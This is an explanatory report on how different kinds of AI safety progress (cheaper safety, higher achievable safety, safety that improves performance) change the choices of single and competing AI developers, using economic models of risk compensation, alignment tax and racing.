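# Three kinds of safety progress: lower cost, greater effectiveness and better performance

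## Three kinds of safety progress

Safety progress is any advance in knowledge or technique that lets people build and run a system with less chance of a disaster. Transport has had many such advances, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now looking for their own, such as ways to keep a model from helping a criminal or pursuing aims its makers never intended. A safer technique does not always lead to a safer product, because the result also depends on what developers do with it. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an online tool from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents this problem as a thought experiment. Researchers discover how to make many AI systems, though not all, act according to human values with a fairly small loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government. Are the systems that companies build afterwards any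 safer?

That depends partly on what the advance changes. A system's *safety level* is the probability that it causes no disaster, as built and used. Its *performance* is how useful or capable it is to its developer and users, apart from its risk.

A *cost reduction* lowers the price of a safety level that developers could already reach. If a laboratory needs a hundred people to check a model for dangerous abilities, a tool that lets ten people do the check equally well is a cost reduction. An *effectiveness gain* raises the highest safety level that anyone can reach at any price. One example is a check that finds a fault no earlier check would have found, however much the laboratory spent. *Performance-enhancing safety* is a measure that also makes the product better for users, so a developer gains from it even without caring about the risk. For example, a model that follows instructions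 more closely does less unintended harm and is easier to sell.

### The safety-performance curve

The safety-performance curve shows the best performance that known methods allow at each level of safety, with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A developer can choose any point on the curve, or end up to the left of it through carelessness, but cannot get to the right of it until someone finds a better method. Money and time spent on safety also appear as lost performance on this graph, because they are not spent on making the system more capable.

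The two axes, safety and usefulness, are hard to measure. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists several possible definitions. One defines safety as the probability that no misaligned action by the developer's own AI directly causes a catastrophe. Another defines usefulness as the developer's speed of progress towards its goals, compared with its speed if it ignored that danger completely, so a safety measure might slow progress by as much as 20%.

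Most people who draw the curve have it slope downward, with more safety meaning less performance. *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* gives the usual reason: for almost any AI agent that achieves a goal safely, there is another that achieves more of it unsafely. Safety restricts the designs a developer may use, so the best permitted design cannot perform better than the best design overall. This argument holds for the set of all possible designs, but developers choose among the few they know how to build. Part of the curve can slope upward because work on safety sometimes turns up a new design that is both safer and better performing.

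Invented figures can illustrate what each kind of advance does. A performance score of 100 is the best that developers could reach before any of the advances.

| Safety level | Performance at the start | After a cost reduction | After an effectiveness gain | After a performance-enhancing measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 90 | 96 | 90 | 104 |
| 95% | 80 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
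| 99% | 60 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| 99.9% | out of reach | out of reach | 40 | out of reach |

Initially, a developer who wants 99% safety instead of 80% gives up 40 points of performance. The cost reduction cuts that sacrifice to 25 points, but 99.9% safety is still unattainable. The effectiveness gain makes 99.9% attainable without changing the tradeoff at lower safety levels, so it makes no difference to a developer who would never give up 60 points of performance. With the performance-enhancing measure, raising safety from 80% to 90% adds four points of performance, so even a developer with no interest in safety would do it. That developer would stop at 90%, because beyond that point more safety reduces performance again.

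The graph also shows the *safety ceiling*, the highest safety level that known methods can achieve for a system with a given performance. The ceiling is the height of the curve at that performance. For a system at 75, the cost reduction raises the ceiling from a little over 95% to 99%. A developer who refuses to build anything weaker than 75 can therefore reach a safety level that it could not reach before, so for that developer the cost reduction is as good as an effectiveness gain. The boundary between the two kinds of progress thus depends on the minimum performance a developer will accept.

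*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence, describes a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that uses the same graph but starts from a required safety level and reads off the capability. Carlsmith's *safety range* is the level of capability that a developer can develop or deploy safely, and the *capability frontier* is the level it has developed or deployed so far. Deployment is safe if and only if the safety range is above the capability frontier. If "safely" means a safety level of 99%, the safety range in the table is 60 at the start and 75 after the cost reduction, so a developer with a system at 80 is outside it both times. If "safely" means 99.9%, there is no safety range until the effectiveness gain. The model treats safety as a yes-or-no matter, which suits a danger that nobody would accept in any degree but leaves out the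 choices developers make between safety levels.

One device can belong to more than one kind, depending on its use. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter defended patents and some other restraints on competition as protection for long-run growth. He saw no more paradox in this than in saying that cars are "traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". Brakes can fit all three kinds of safety progress. A driver without brakes can still be fairly safe at walking pace. If that level of safety is enough, brakes are a cost reduction, because the driver gives up less speed for the same safety. For a driver who has to keep up with traffic on a busy road, brakes are an effectiveness gain, because no amount of care could have made that speed as safe without them. A racing driver with better brakes can slow down later before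 each bend and finish the lap sooner. Here brakes are performance-enhancing safety, since the driver would want them for the lap time alone. Schumpeter's faster cars also hint at risk compensation, the habit of taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Railways had already used air brakes both to stop trains more reliably and to run them faster.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers call the cost of safety, or a large part of it, the *alignment tax* (some authors say safety tax). LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with an unaligned alternative. The cost may be developers' time, computing power or lost performance as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher,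 who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

Many technical papers use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two test results:

alignment tax = general test score before safety training − general test score after safety training

If a model scores 80 before safety training and 77 after it, the tax is 3. Anyone with both models can measure this, but the definition leaves out the developer's effort. If a developer spends six months on safety training without lowering the model's test scores, the tax is zero by this definition but heavy by LessWrong's.

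Even the broad definition of the alignment tax excludes some safety costs. Christiano's overview slide for the talk, in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's impacts. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that the slide applies the tax only to alignment. An AI system that tries to do what its operators want can still make mistakes, and money spent on preventing them improves safety but is not part of the tax.

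Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to pay it, which means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* adds that this can be achieved by persuading single actors or through coordination that lets a whole group pay together. The other response is to reduce the tax until it is small enough for developers to accept, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

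On the graph, a developer who gives up performance for safety moves along the curve, while researchers who reduce the tax move the curve itself. Redwood Research makes nearly the same division, between a bigger "safety budget" and better safety technology, but says this division works when a developer picks the measures that provide the most safety for their cost. A company that acts to satisfy regulators, the public or uneasy staff will pick the measures that satisfy them, and may adopt an expensive, visible technique over a cheap, effective one.

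The phrase "reducing the tax" fully covers cost reductions but only partly covers safety measures that improve performance. LessWrong's best case is "No Tax", in which alignment doesn't reduce performance and there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system. *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes a better case, in which alignment makes the system more capable. A 2023 paper quoted on Wiktionary uses the term "safety dividend" for cases where greater rationality makes a system both more capable and safer. With no tax, developers have no reason to refuse a safety measure, but those who don't care about the risk have no reason to adopt it either. With a negative tax, self-interest is reason enough for them to adopt it.

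The term "alignment tax" does not cover effectiveness gains. The tax is the difference in cost between an aligned system and an unaligned one, so it presupposes that developers know how to build both. Before a cost reduction, a sufficiently willing developer could have achieved the same safety at a higher cost, whereas before an effectiveness gain no developer could have achieved it at all. Calling the tax infinite in the second case obscures this difference, though LessWrong's worst case, "Max Tax", comes close to that description. In that case, alignment takes away all of the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI.

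### Three meanings of substitute and complement

Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, as with tea and coffee, and complements if it makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. Writers on AI have described safety and performance as both substitutes and complements. These descriptions often don't contradict each other, because the terms can refer to the technology, a developer's preferences or rivals' choices.

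A single model can represent all three kinds of safety progress. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a race model that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. Several firms compete to build a transformative AI system. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, and it receives the prize only if it avoids disaster.

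In this model, safety and performance are substitutes in technology because a firm that cuts safety gets a higher score. Where the curve slopes upward, they are complements in technology. These terms describe the slope of the curve and don't depend on anyone's preferences.

In the firms' preferences the same two goods are complements. The prize is worth nothing after a disaster, so a firm that has won can expect

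safety level × value of the prize

and one more percentage point of safety is worth 1% of the prize. If the prize is $100 million, that is $1 million; if it is $10 billion, $100 million. The more the system can do for its owner, the more the owner stands to lose. No public spirit is necessary for this. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) assumes developers who value performance for itself and safety only as far as it secures the returns to performance. Redwood Research expects something similar of a reasonable developer under pressure: if each further step of progress is worth less to it than the last, then anything that makes it more powerful will lead it to spend more on safety. The essay adds that the effect is weaker in practice, because advances leak to competitors. Other preferences are possible. A company that needs one claim to distinction, as the maker of either the most capable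 model or the safest, would treat the two as substitutes.

In the race model, one developer's caution and another's are complements, since a firm that cuts its safety encourages its competitors to cut theirs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that a company that shifts investment from safety to speed improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others can regain their places by doing the same, and the cuts could continue until winning has little value.

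Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe. Unlike companies, the participants had no shareholders or business reputation to protect, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it dominates in the AI industry. One developer's caution can also substitute for another's. If the leading developer slows down to make its system safer, one close behind may cut its own safety work to try to overtake.

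## How one developer responds to each kind

A developer without competitors is the simplest case, because its safety level depends only on what safety costs and how much it wants safety. A small invented model, not taken from any published source, can illustrate how such a developer responds to each kind of progress. In the model, the system's performance is fixed, so the developer decides only how much safety effort to buy.

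It buys x units of effort at a price of c each, and its safety level is

a(1 − e^(−x))

where e is about 2.718 and a is the safety ceiling. With no effort the level is zero and disaster is certain. Each further unit closes about 63% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so effort has diminishing returns. If the developer values avoiding disaster at V, it chooses x to maximize

V·a(1 − e^(−x)) − c·x

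It keeps buying until another unit would bring in only what it costs, which happens when V·a·e^(−x) = c. Substituting this into the formula for the safety level gives

safety level = a − c/V

The developer stops short of the ceiling by c/V, where c is the price of effort and V is the value of avoiding disaster. If V·a is less than c, even the first unit of effort is not worth its price, so the developer buys none.

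Suppose V is $10 million, c is $1 million and a is 0.8. The developer spends $2.08 million and reaches a safety level of 0.70. If a cost reduction halves c, the price of effort, the safety level rises to 0.75 while spending falls to $1.39 million, so a smaller safety budget is poor evidence that a developer has become less safe. If an effectiveness gain instead raises a, the ceiling on safety, to 0.9, the level rises to 0.80 and spending rises to $2.20 million, because each unit of effort now achieves more.

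The two advances help different developers. The table gives the safety level for four values of V.

| Value of avoiding disaster | At the start | Price of effort halved | Ceiling raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| $2 million | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| $10 million | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| $100 million | 0.79 | 0.795 | 0.89 |

Lowering the cost of safety effort helps most with developers who care a little about disaster. Those who care a great deal are already close to the maximum achievable safety, so they gain almost nothing until that maximum rises. A developer who doesn't care about disaster at all (V = 0) buys no safety in any of these cases.

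Performance-enhancing safety can motivate even a developer with no interest in safety. If each unit of effort also adds b to the value of the product, the net cost of effort is c − b. While b is smaller than c, this works like a cost reduction. With b at $0.5 million, the developer in the main example again reaches a safety level of 0.75. Once b exceeds c, effort pays for itself without any safety benefit, and the developer pushes the safety level towards the ceiling even if V is zero. A cost reduction can also bring c below b. If b is $0.8 million, cutting c from $1 million to $0.5 million makes effort profitable even when V is zero.

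Users will pay for only so much safety effort. Suppose the first two units each add $1.5 million to the product's value and later units add nothing. A developer with V at zero buys two units and reaches 0.69. The developer with V at $10 million would have bought 2.08 units anyway, so it stays at 0.70 and only earns more money.

### When the developer can also choose performance

None of these advances could reduce safety, because the developer had no way to trade a safety gain for more performance. Real developers can respond to a safety advance by building a more capable system or deploying it more widely. This response, called risk compensation, can offset some or all of the safety gain, or even reduce safety overall. It is also known as the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars. Economists distinguish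 it from crowding out, in which a developer responds to other people's safety work by doing less of its own.

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) studies this response in a model of a single AI developer. People outside the company do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses C, which represents how capable and how widely deployed its system is. The probability that the system does not cause an existential catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is e^(−C/S), so it decreases with C and increases with S.

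If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth C + k to the developer. Here k is the value of life without AI, on a scale where catastrophe counts as zero, and one unit of C is whatever increase in capability is worth one unit to the developer. The developer therefore maximizes

e^(−C/S) · (C + k)

A small increase in capability raises the value of survival in the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival in the proportion 1/S. The best choice is where these are equal, which gives

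C = S − k

survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If S is no greater than k, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain.

When k is zero, the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. The probability of survival is then e^(−1), or 37%, however much safety work anyone does, because the developer converts the whole gain into capability. Safety work raises survival when k is negative, but when k is positive, which Trammell presumes is more typical, it lowers survival once the developer has started to build. For example, when k is 1, survival is 100% at S = 1, where the developer builds nothing, 61% at S = 2 and 45% at S = 5.

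As S rises from 2 to 5, the developer raises C from 1 to 4. If it had kept C at 1, survival would have risen from 61% to 82%.

Survival falls because k stays the same while S and C grow. Suppose S doubles from 2 to 4. The developer's best choice is then to double C + k, also from 2 to 4. Since k remains 1, C has to triple from 1 to 3. Capability has grown faster than safety work, so survival is lower. A developer that gets little from AI mostly stands to lose the life it already has, so it takes few risks. As AI offers more, that existing life counts for less in the decision.

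The effect is largest where safety work makes a technology worth using at all. In Trammell's example, if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

The developer is better off by its own standards, because its expected value rises from 1.21 at S = 2 to 2.25 at S = 5 even though the probability of survival falls. The people who lose out are those who care more about survival, relative to capability, than the developer does. A commenter on the post doubted that AI safety researchers and laboratory staff differ much in this preference, and thought they were more likely to disagree about the size of the risk. Trammell agreed that such disagreement matters, perhaps more than preferences, but expected their preferences to differ too.

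The order of events also matters. If the developer chose C before the outside safety work arrived, that work could only raise survival. In reality, developers respond after a delay, so a safety advance can reduce risk for a time even if they later offset it completely.

### Safety work as cheaper capability

Trammell explains the result with the example of a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. A government that wants people to eat more carrots funds better farming methods. Farmers can now grow 1.2 carrots with the land and labor that used to produce one, so the price of carrots falls. The shopper will probably buy at least as many carrots as before, but she may buy more or fewer potatoes. If she sees the two vegetables as much the same, she will replace potatoes with carrots. If she likes a certain ratio of the two in her stew, she will spend some of the money she saves on more potatoes.

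In the AI model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Doubling S lets the developer have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, which amounts to halving the price of capability. Safety work in this model is therefore like the carrot-farming research, and a government should fund it if it wants more capability.

The effect on survival then depends on the developer's preferences. When k is zero, the developer values survival multiplied by capability. A shopper with such preferences spends a fixed share of her budget on each good, so cheaper carrots don't change how many potatoes she buys. A positive k makes survival and capability easier to substitute for each other, so cheaper capability leads the developer to choose less survival.

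"Substitute" here describes how a buyer responds when a price falls. Survival and capability are substitutes in this sense for Trammell's developer whenever k is positive and the developer is building. But they are complements under the definition based on value, because an extra percentage point of survival is worth more when C is larger. A developer can therefore have more to lose from a disaster and still choose less safety.

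Trammell's conclusion does not depend on the exact formula for survival. At zero capability the chance of survival is already 100%, so safety work can only help at higher levels. Another commenter objected that some useful AI poses no existential threat, whereas in the formula any capability above zero carries some risk. Trammell replied that zero could stand for the highest capability that is still completely safe, and tried another formula, 1 − C²/S, in which risk grows very slowly at first. With k at zero, survival is then 67% for any S. With k at 1, survival still falls as safety work increases, from 80% at S = 5 to 75% at S = 16.

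### The three kinds in Trammell's model

An increase in S is a cost reduction, because the developer gives up less capability for any given chance of survival. A developer that insists on a certain level of capability, though, would experience the increase as a gain in effectiveness. Some invented additions to the model can separate the three kinds.

Suppose any AI system, however weak, carries a further 20% risk of a catastrophe that no known method can prevent. If the developer builds anything, the chance of survival is 0.8·e^(−C/S). An effectiveness gain cuts the 20% risk to 10%. This multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor at every level of capability, so a developer that is already building has no reason to change C. With S at 5 and k at 1, the chance of survival rises from 36% to 40%, with no risk compensation.

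A developer that has so far built nothing may respond differently. With S at 2 and k still at 1, the 20% risk is just enough to make building a system not worthwhile, so the developer doesn't build and survival is 100%. At a 10% risk, building becomes worthwhile, so the developer builds and survival drops to 55%.

The effect of performance-enhancing safety on survival depends largely on how the measure improves the product. In an example that leaves out the unpreventable risk and again sets k to 1, a measure raises S from 5 to 6. If the measure doesn't benefit users, the developer raises C from 4 to 5 and survival falls from 45% to 43%. If it also gives users a benefit worth one unit that needs no additional capability, such as fewer errors in work the system already does, the developer has more to lose. It therefore leaves C at 4, and survival rises to 51%. If the measure instead doubles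 the value of every unit of capability, the developer raises C to 5.5 and survival falls to 40%.

### When performance reaches a limit

The most extreme results depend on the assumption that more capability is always worth having. Usually there is a *performance boundary* beyond which more performance is impossible or costs too much. This boundary also matters when developers compete. If C cannot go above 4 and k is 1, survival first falls and then rises as safety work increases.

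| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Survival | Survival with no limit on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 5 | 4 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 4 | 67% | 41% |
| 40 | 4 | 90% | 38% |

From S = 1 to S = 5, the developer adds one unit of capability for each additional unit of safety work. It reaches the boundary at S = 5, and further safety work only increases survival. But survival doesn't return to 61%, its level at S = 2, until S reaches 8.

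Trammell thinks aviation followed such a U-shaped path. Once aircraft were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash. Airlines had little reason to offset this gain with riskier flying, since even flying as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money. In American stock-car racing, by contrast, going slightly faster often makes a driver much more likely to win, so drivers have a strong reason to respond to safety improvements by driving faster.

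Heroin is a more extreme example. It currently kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its danger keeps most people away from it. Trammell suspects that if heroin were as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than drink now, and that it would cause more deaths than alcohol does.

The sudden change at S = 5 is a product of the simplified model. Trammell expects real compensation to weaken gradually near the boundary. Making aircraft 1% safer might make pilots slightly more careless, but not 1% more. He also accepts that most of the safety measures researchers have studied do some good. Without a boundary, the model would imply that much of the safety work in older industries had backfired, which is hard to reconcile with their records. The boundary is one explanation for the better results. Another is that drivers and companies take time to adjust, although this also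 means that a study may end before they have fully done so.

### Whether AI developers are holding back

Risk compensation is possible only if concern about safety keeps developers below the performance boundary. One commenter on Trammell's post objected that AI developers were not showing "meaningful restraint" and might never do so. If developers go as fast as they can regardless of the danger, safety work cannot make them go faster, so it lowers the risk.

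Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint in 2024 but thought there was a good chance this would change. AI systems were then neither very capable nor very dangerous, so developers gave up little by being cautious. A future system might offer enormous benefits but carry a large risk of catastrophe. A developer might use such a system far less than it could, and would then have much more room to respond to a safety advance.

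Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, is now showing some restraint. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the industry should slow down, though not stop. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. In a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

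Another of Anthropic's decisions fits Trammell's model more closely. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Here a safety advance would lead directly to wider use of more capable models, so the commenter's objection no longer holds for every developer. Whether the wider use would cancel the benefit of better filters depends on how much additional danger the new models bring and how well the filters work.

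A developer can hold back only for problems it recognizes. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow deployment while such a problem remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may deploy a system despite them. Dai argues that solving legible problems can have little value or even do harm, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. This argument depends on leaders waiting until a problem they understand is solved. Under enough competitive pressure they might deploy anyway, and solving the problem would then improve safety without bringing deployment forward.

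Dai is partly concerned that a safety advance can reduce the risk developers perceive by more than it reduces the actual risk. Trammell's model can represent this too. Suppose k is 1, there is no limit on capability, and new safety work raises S from 5 to 6, but the developer believes S is now 10. The developer therefore raises C from 4 to 9, and survival falls from 45% to 22%. If tests then reveal the true value of S, the developer cuts C to 5 and survival recovers to 43%, although the tests have not made the system safer.

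## How competing developers respond to each kind

A developer that makes its system safer gives up some money or capability, and if it has rivals, it can also lose the market to them. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Rivalry also complicates the response to a safety advance, because competitors may have the same advance. Each developer can use it to build a safer system, or a more capable one at the old level of risk, and has to guess what the others will do. Economists analyze such situations by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

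### A contest for one prize

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, contains a race model that is simple enough to show where each kind of safety progress would enter. Every developer buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety. If X_p is the compute spent on performance and X_s the compute spent on safety, then

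performance: p = B·X_p^β

safety: s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

A and B are the productivity of the two kinds of work. The exponents α and β give the returns to compute. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute yields twice the result. The parameter θ (theta) is the strength of the tradeoff. At θ = 0 performance has no effect on safety, and at θ = 1 doubling performance halves s.

The odds against a disaster are s, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that none happens. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a developer with performance p = 60 against a rival's 40 wins 60% of the time. The winner collects the prize only if there is no disaster, and every developer may also suffer a loss if there is one. Depending on the version of the model, either every developer or only the winner can cause the disaster.

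The authors found no general analytical solution, so they had a program adjust each developer's spending until no developer wanted to change its own. They tested their claims at a finite number of parameter values, which is weaker evidence than a proof, and call the claims "robust observations about the model's behavior".

A cost reduction in this model is a rise in A. The paper does not work out what happens when A rises for all developers at once, but the equations are easy to solve for two identical developers. Suppose they compete for $100 million, only the winner can cause a disaster, a disaster costs nothing beyond the lost prize, α and β are 0.5, and θ is 1. If A is set so that each developer ends up with a 90% chance of no disaster, each spends $9.0 million on performance and $2.25 million on safety.

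If A doubled and neither developer changed its spending, the odds of no disaster would rise from 9 to 18, or from a 90% chance to 94.7%. But each developer cuts its safety spending to $1.55 million and raises its performance spending to $10.1 million, so the chance rises only to 93.4%, about seven-tenths of that gain. The extra performance spending gives neither an advantage, since each still has an even chance of the prize.

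The model does not include effectiveness gains. With enough compute, s can grow without limit, so the chance of avoiding disaster can approach 100%. One way to add a lower ceiling, which the paper does not do, is to multiply that chance by a number a, such as 0.8. Raising a then increases a developer's expected winnings by the same proportion whatever it spends, which affects its choices exactly as cheaper compute would. In the example, raising the ceiling from 80% to 90% leads both developers to spend an eighth more on both performance and safety. The two increases cancel out in the odds, so the chance of no disaster also rises by the full eighth, from 72% to 81%. At other values of θ they would not cancel.

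### Safety that wins customers

The model allows θ to be negative, in which case better performance makes safety cheaper. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this may happen where only safe systems sell well, as with autonomous vehicles, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. But they also point out that letting a car drive itself on city streets as well as highways improves its performance while making safety more expensive. The sign of θ can therefore depend on whether developers improve a system or use it more widely.

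A negative θ means that performance helps safety, whereas performance-enhancing safety would require safety to help performance. In the paper's contest, buyers consider only performance, p, so a developer that makes its car safer without making it more capable wins no additional customers.

A small change, again not in the paper, supplies the missing link. Let the contest depend on p·s^φ instead of p alone, where φ (phi) is the weight that buyers give to safety. Substituting the formula for s gives

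p·s^φ = A^φ · X_s^(αφ) · p^(1 − θφ)

Safety spending now improves a developer's chance of winning. Extra performance improves that chance less than before if θ is positive, because the lost safety makes the product less attractive to buyers. The table shows the result for the same two developers.

| | Safety spending, each | Performance spending, each | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $2.25 million | $9.0 million | 90% |
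| Safety work twice as productive (A doubled) | $1.55 million | $10.1 million | 93.4% |
| Buyers give weight to safety (φ = 0.5) | $7.0 million | $4.9 million | 95.6% |

Both developers spent less on safety when it became cheaper. When safety helped them win the contest, they spent three times as much on it, and the competition that had led them to spend on performance now led them to spend on safety.

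### Cheaper compute

The paper's first result is about the price of compute rather than the price of safety. When developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. This is because a developer that doubles both of its inputs multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the factor is 1.41 when θ is 0, so the developer becomes safer. When θ is 2, the factor is 0.71, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it.

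This condition does not apply to cost reductions in safety. In the two-developer example with θ raised to 2 and the chance of no disaster still starting at 90%, halving the price of compute lowers that chance to about 88%, while doubling A raises it to about 93%. Cheaper compute helps developers with both safety and performance, whereas a higher A directly helps only with safety, although some of the benefit spills over to performance.

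Nobody knows θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, which would suggest that θ is low. This evidence is weak because the experiment varied model size rather than the compute spent on each goal, and because a model that avoids harmful answers may still be dangerous in other ways.

If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals become practically unable to compete, and it can turn its resources to safety until a disaster is almost impossible. This requires a fixed prize, because a developer that wants performance for its own sake would keep buying it. A smaller subsidy can make safety worse. Jensen explains in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, that safety can be especially bad when one developer is only slightly ahead, because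 those behind may trade safety for performance to catch up. Trailing participants tended to do this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

Helping the more cautious developer can also be unwise. If its competitor believes safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the cautious developer is better. If the two differ only somewhat, the subsidy may do more harm than good, because the competitor cuts safety to keep up and the cautious developer can't make up for it. A safety technique available to only one developer might have similar effects, since it frees some of that developer's compute for performance.

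### When developers can spend the gain

GovAI's thought experiment about a widely shared alignment breakthrough comes from another model, by Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, explains the puzzle by risk compensation, in which companies take on riskier and more capable systems to beat their rivals, and this can cancel the breakthrough's entire benefit.

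On the invented safety-performance curve from the beginning of this report, a developer starts with 90% safety and a performance of 90. After the cost reduction, it can choose either 95% safety at the same performance or a performance of 96 at the same safety. If its rivals choose 96, it may lose the prize by staying at 90.

The performance boundary limits how much of the safety gain a developer can trade for performance. Suppose that any performance above 92 is too expensive. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives about 88% safety at a performance of 92 before the advance and about 93% after it. A developer that was already at 92 keeps the whole gain as safety. One that was at 90 can use a little of the gain to raise performance, then has to take the rest as safety.

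Companies that do not care about safety already operate at the boundary, so Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety advances may be most useful with them. In the model, only the largest advances are guaranteed to bring an improvement when companies are more cautious. The group adds that an advance might also help researchers push the boundary outward, and companies would then trade away some of the gain.

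Total risk can also rise in this model, as it could for Trammell's single developer. The authors think this is "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires two restrictive assumptions. Who wins must depend on performance through one particular formula, and the safety improvement must work at every level of performance.

The kinds of progress differ under the second of these assumptions. A cost reduction that works for systems of any strength gives racing developers the most to spend. An effectiveness gain that only weak systems can use, like the one in the original table, gives them nothing to spend and leaves the risk unchanged. Competition instead encourages developers to adopt a safety measure that improves performance, since any developer that wants to win would adopt it and rivals have to do the same to keep up.

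### Racing against a rising safety threshold

An effectiveness gain matters more to racing developers if it applies to the strong systems they want to build. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a similar case. Two firms choose at each moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises independently at a steady rate. The threshold resembles Carlsmith's safety range. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays below it, but once that firm is above it, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time.

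The firms do not pay for safety and cannot influence the threshold, so they decide only whether to advance beyond it. When the danger above the threshold is low, racing is the only stable outcome found among strategies based on current positions. When the danger is high, the only one found is pacing, in which tied firms that have reached the threshold advance no faster than it does. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

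Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year at full speed, and the threshold rises half as fast as the firms could advance. Both firms then do better by pacing together than by racing together if racing carries a constant yearly hazard of more than 10%. If the threshold rises at nine-tenths of full speed, the same is true for any hazard above 2%.

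Even so, Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Each firm compares pacing with what it would gain by pulling ahead alone and taking profits from its rival. So even if an advance makes restraint attractive to every firm, they may still race. Pacing is harder still when rivals can't immediately observe a firm's internal systems, because the firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

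### Opposite predictions about competition

These models suggest that fiercer competition makes AI more dangerous, but it should make AI safer where buyers reward safety. The contest with φ, the weight that buyers give to safety, can produce either result. Suppose that performance does not affect safety (θ = 0), that α is still 0.5, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a lone developer, certain of the prize, would choose a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. The table shows the chance of avoiding disaster that each developer chooses when it has rivals.

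| Weight of safety in the contest (φ) | One developer | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 90% | 87.1% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 92.1% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Two forces are at work. A developer with rivals expects a smaller share of the prize, so it has less to lose from a disaster and buys less safety. Against this, buyers may give it a reason to be safer than the others. Rivalry raises safety above the lone developer's level when

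φ > number of developers × the chance of disaster a lone developer accepts

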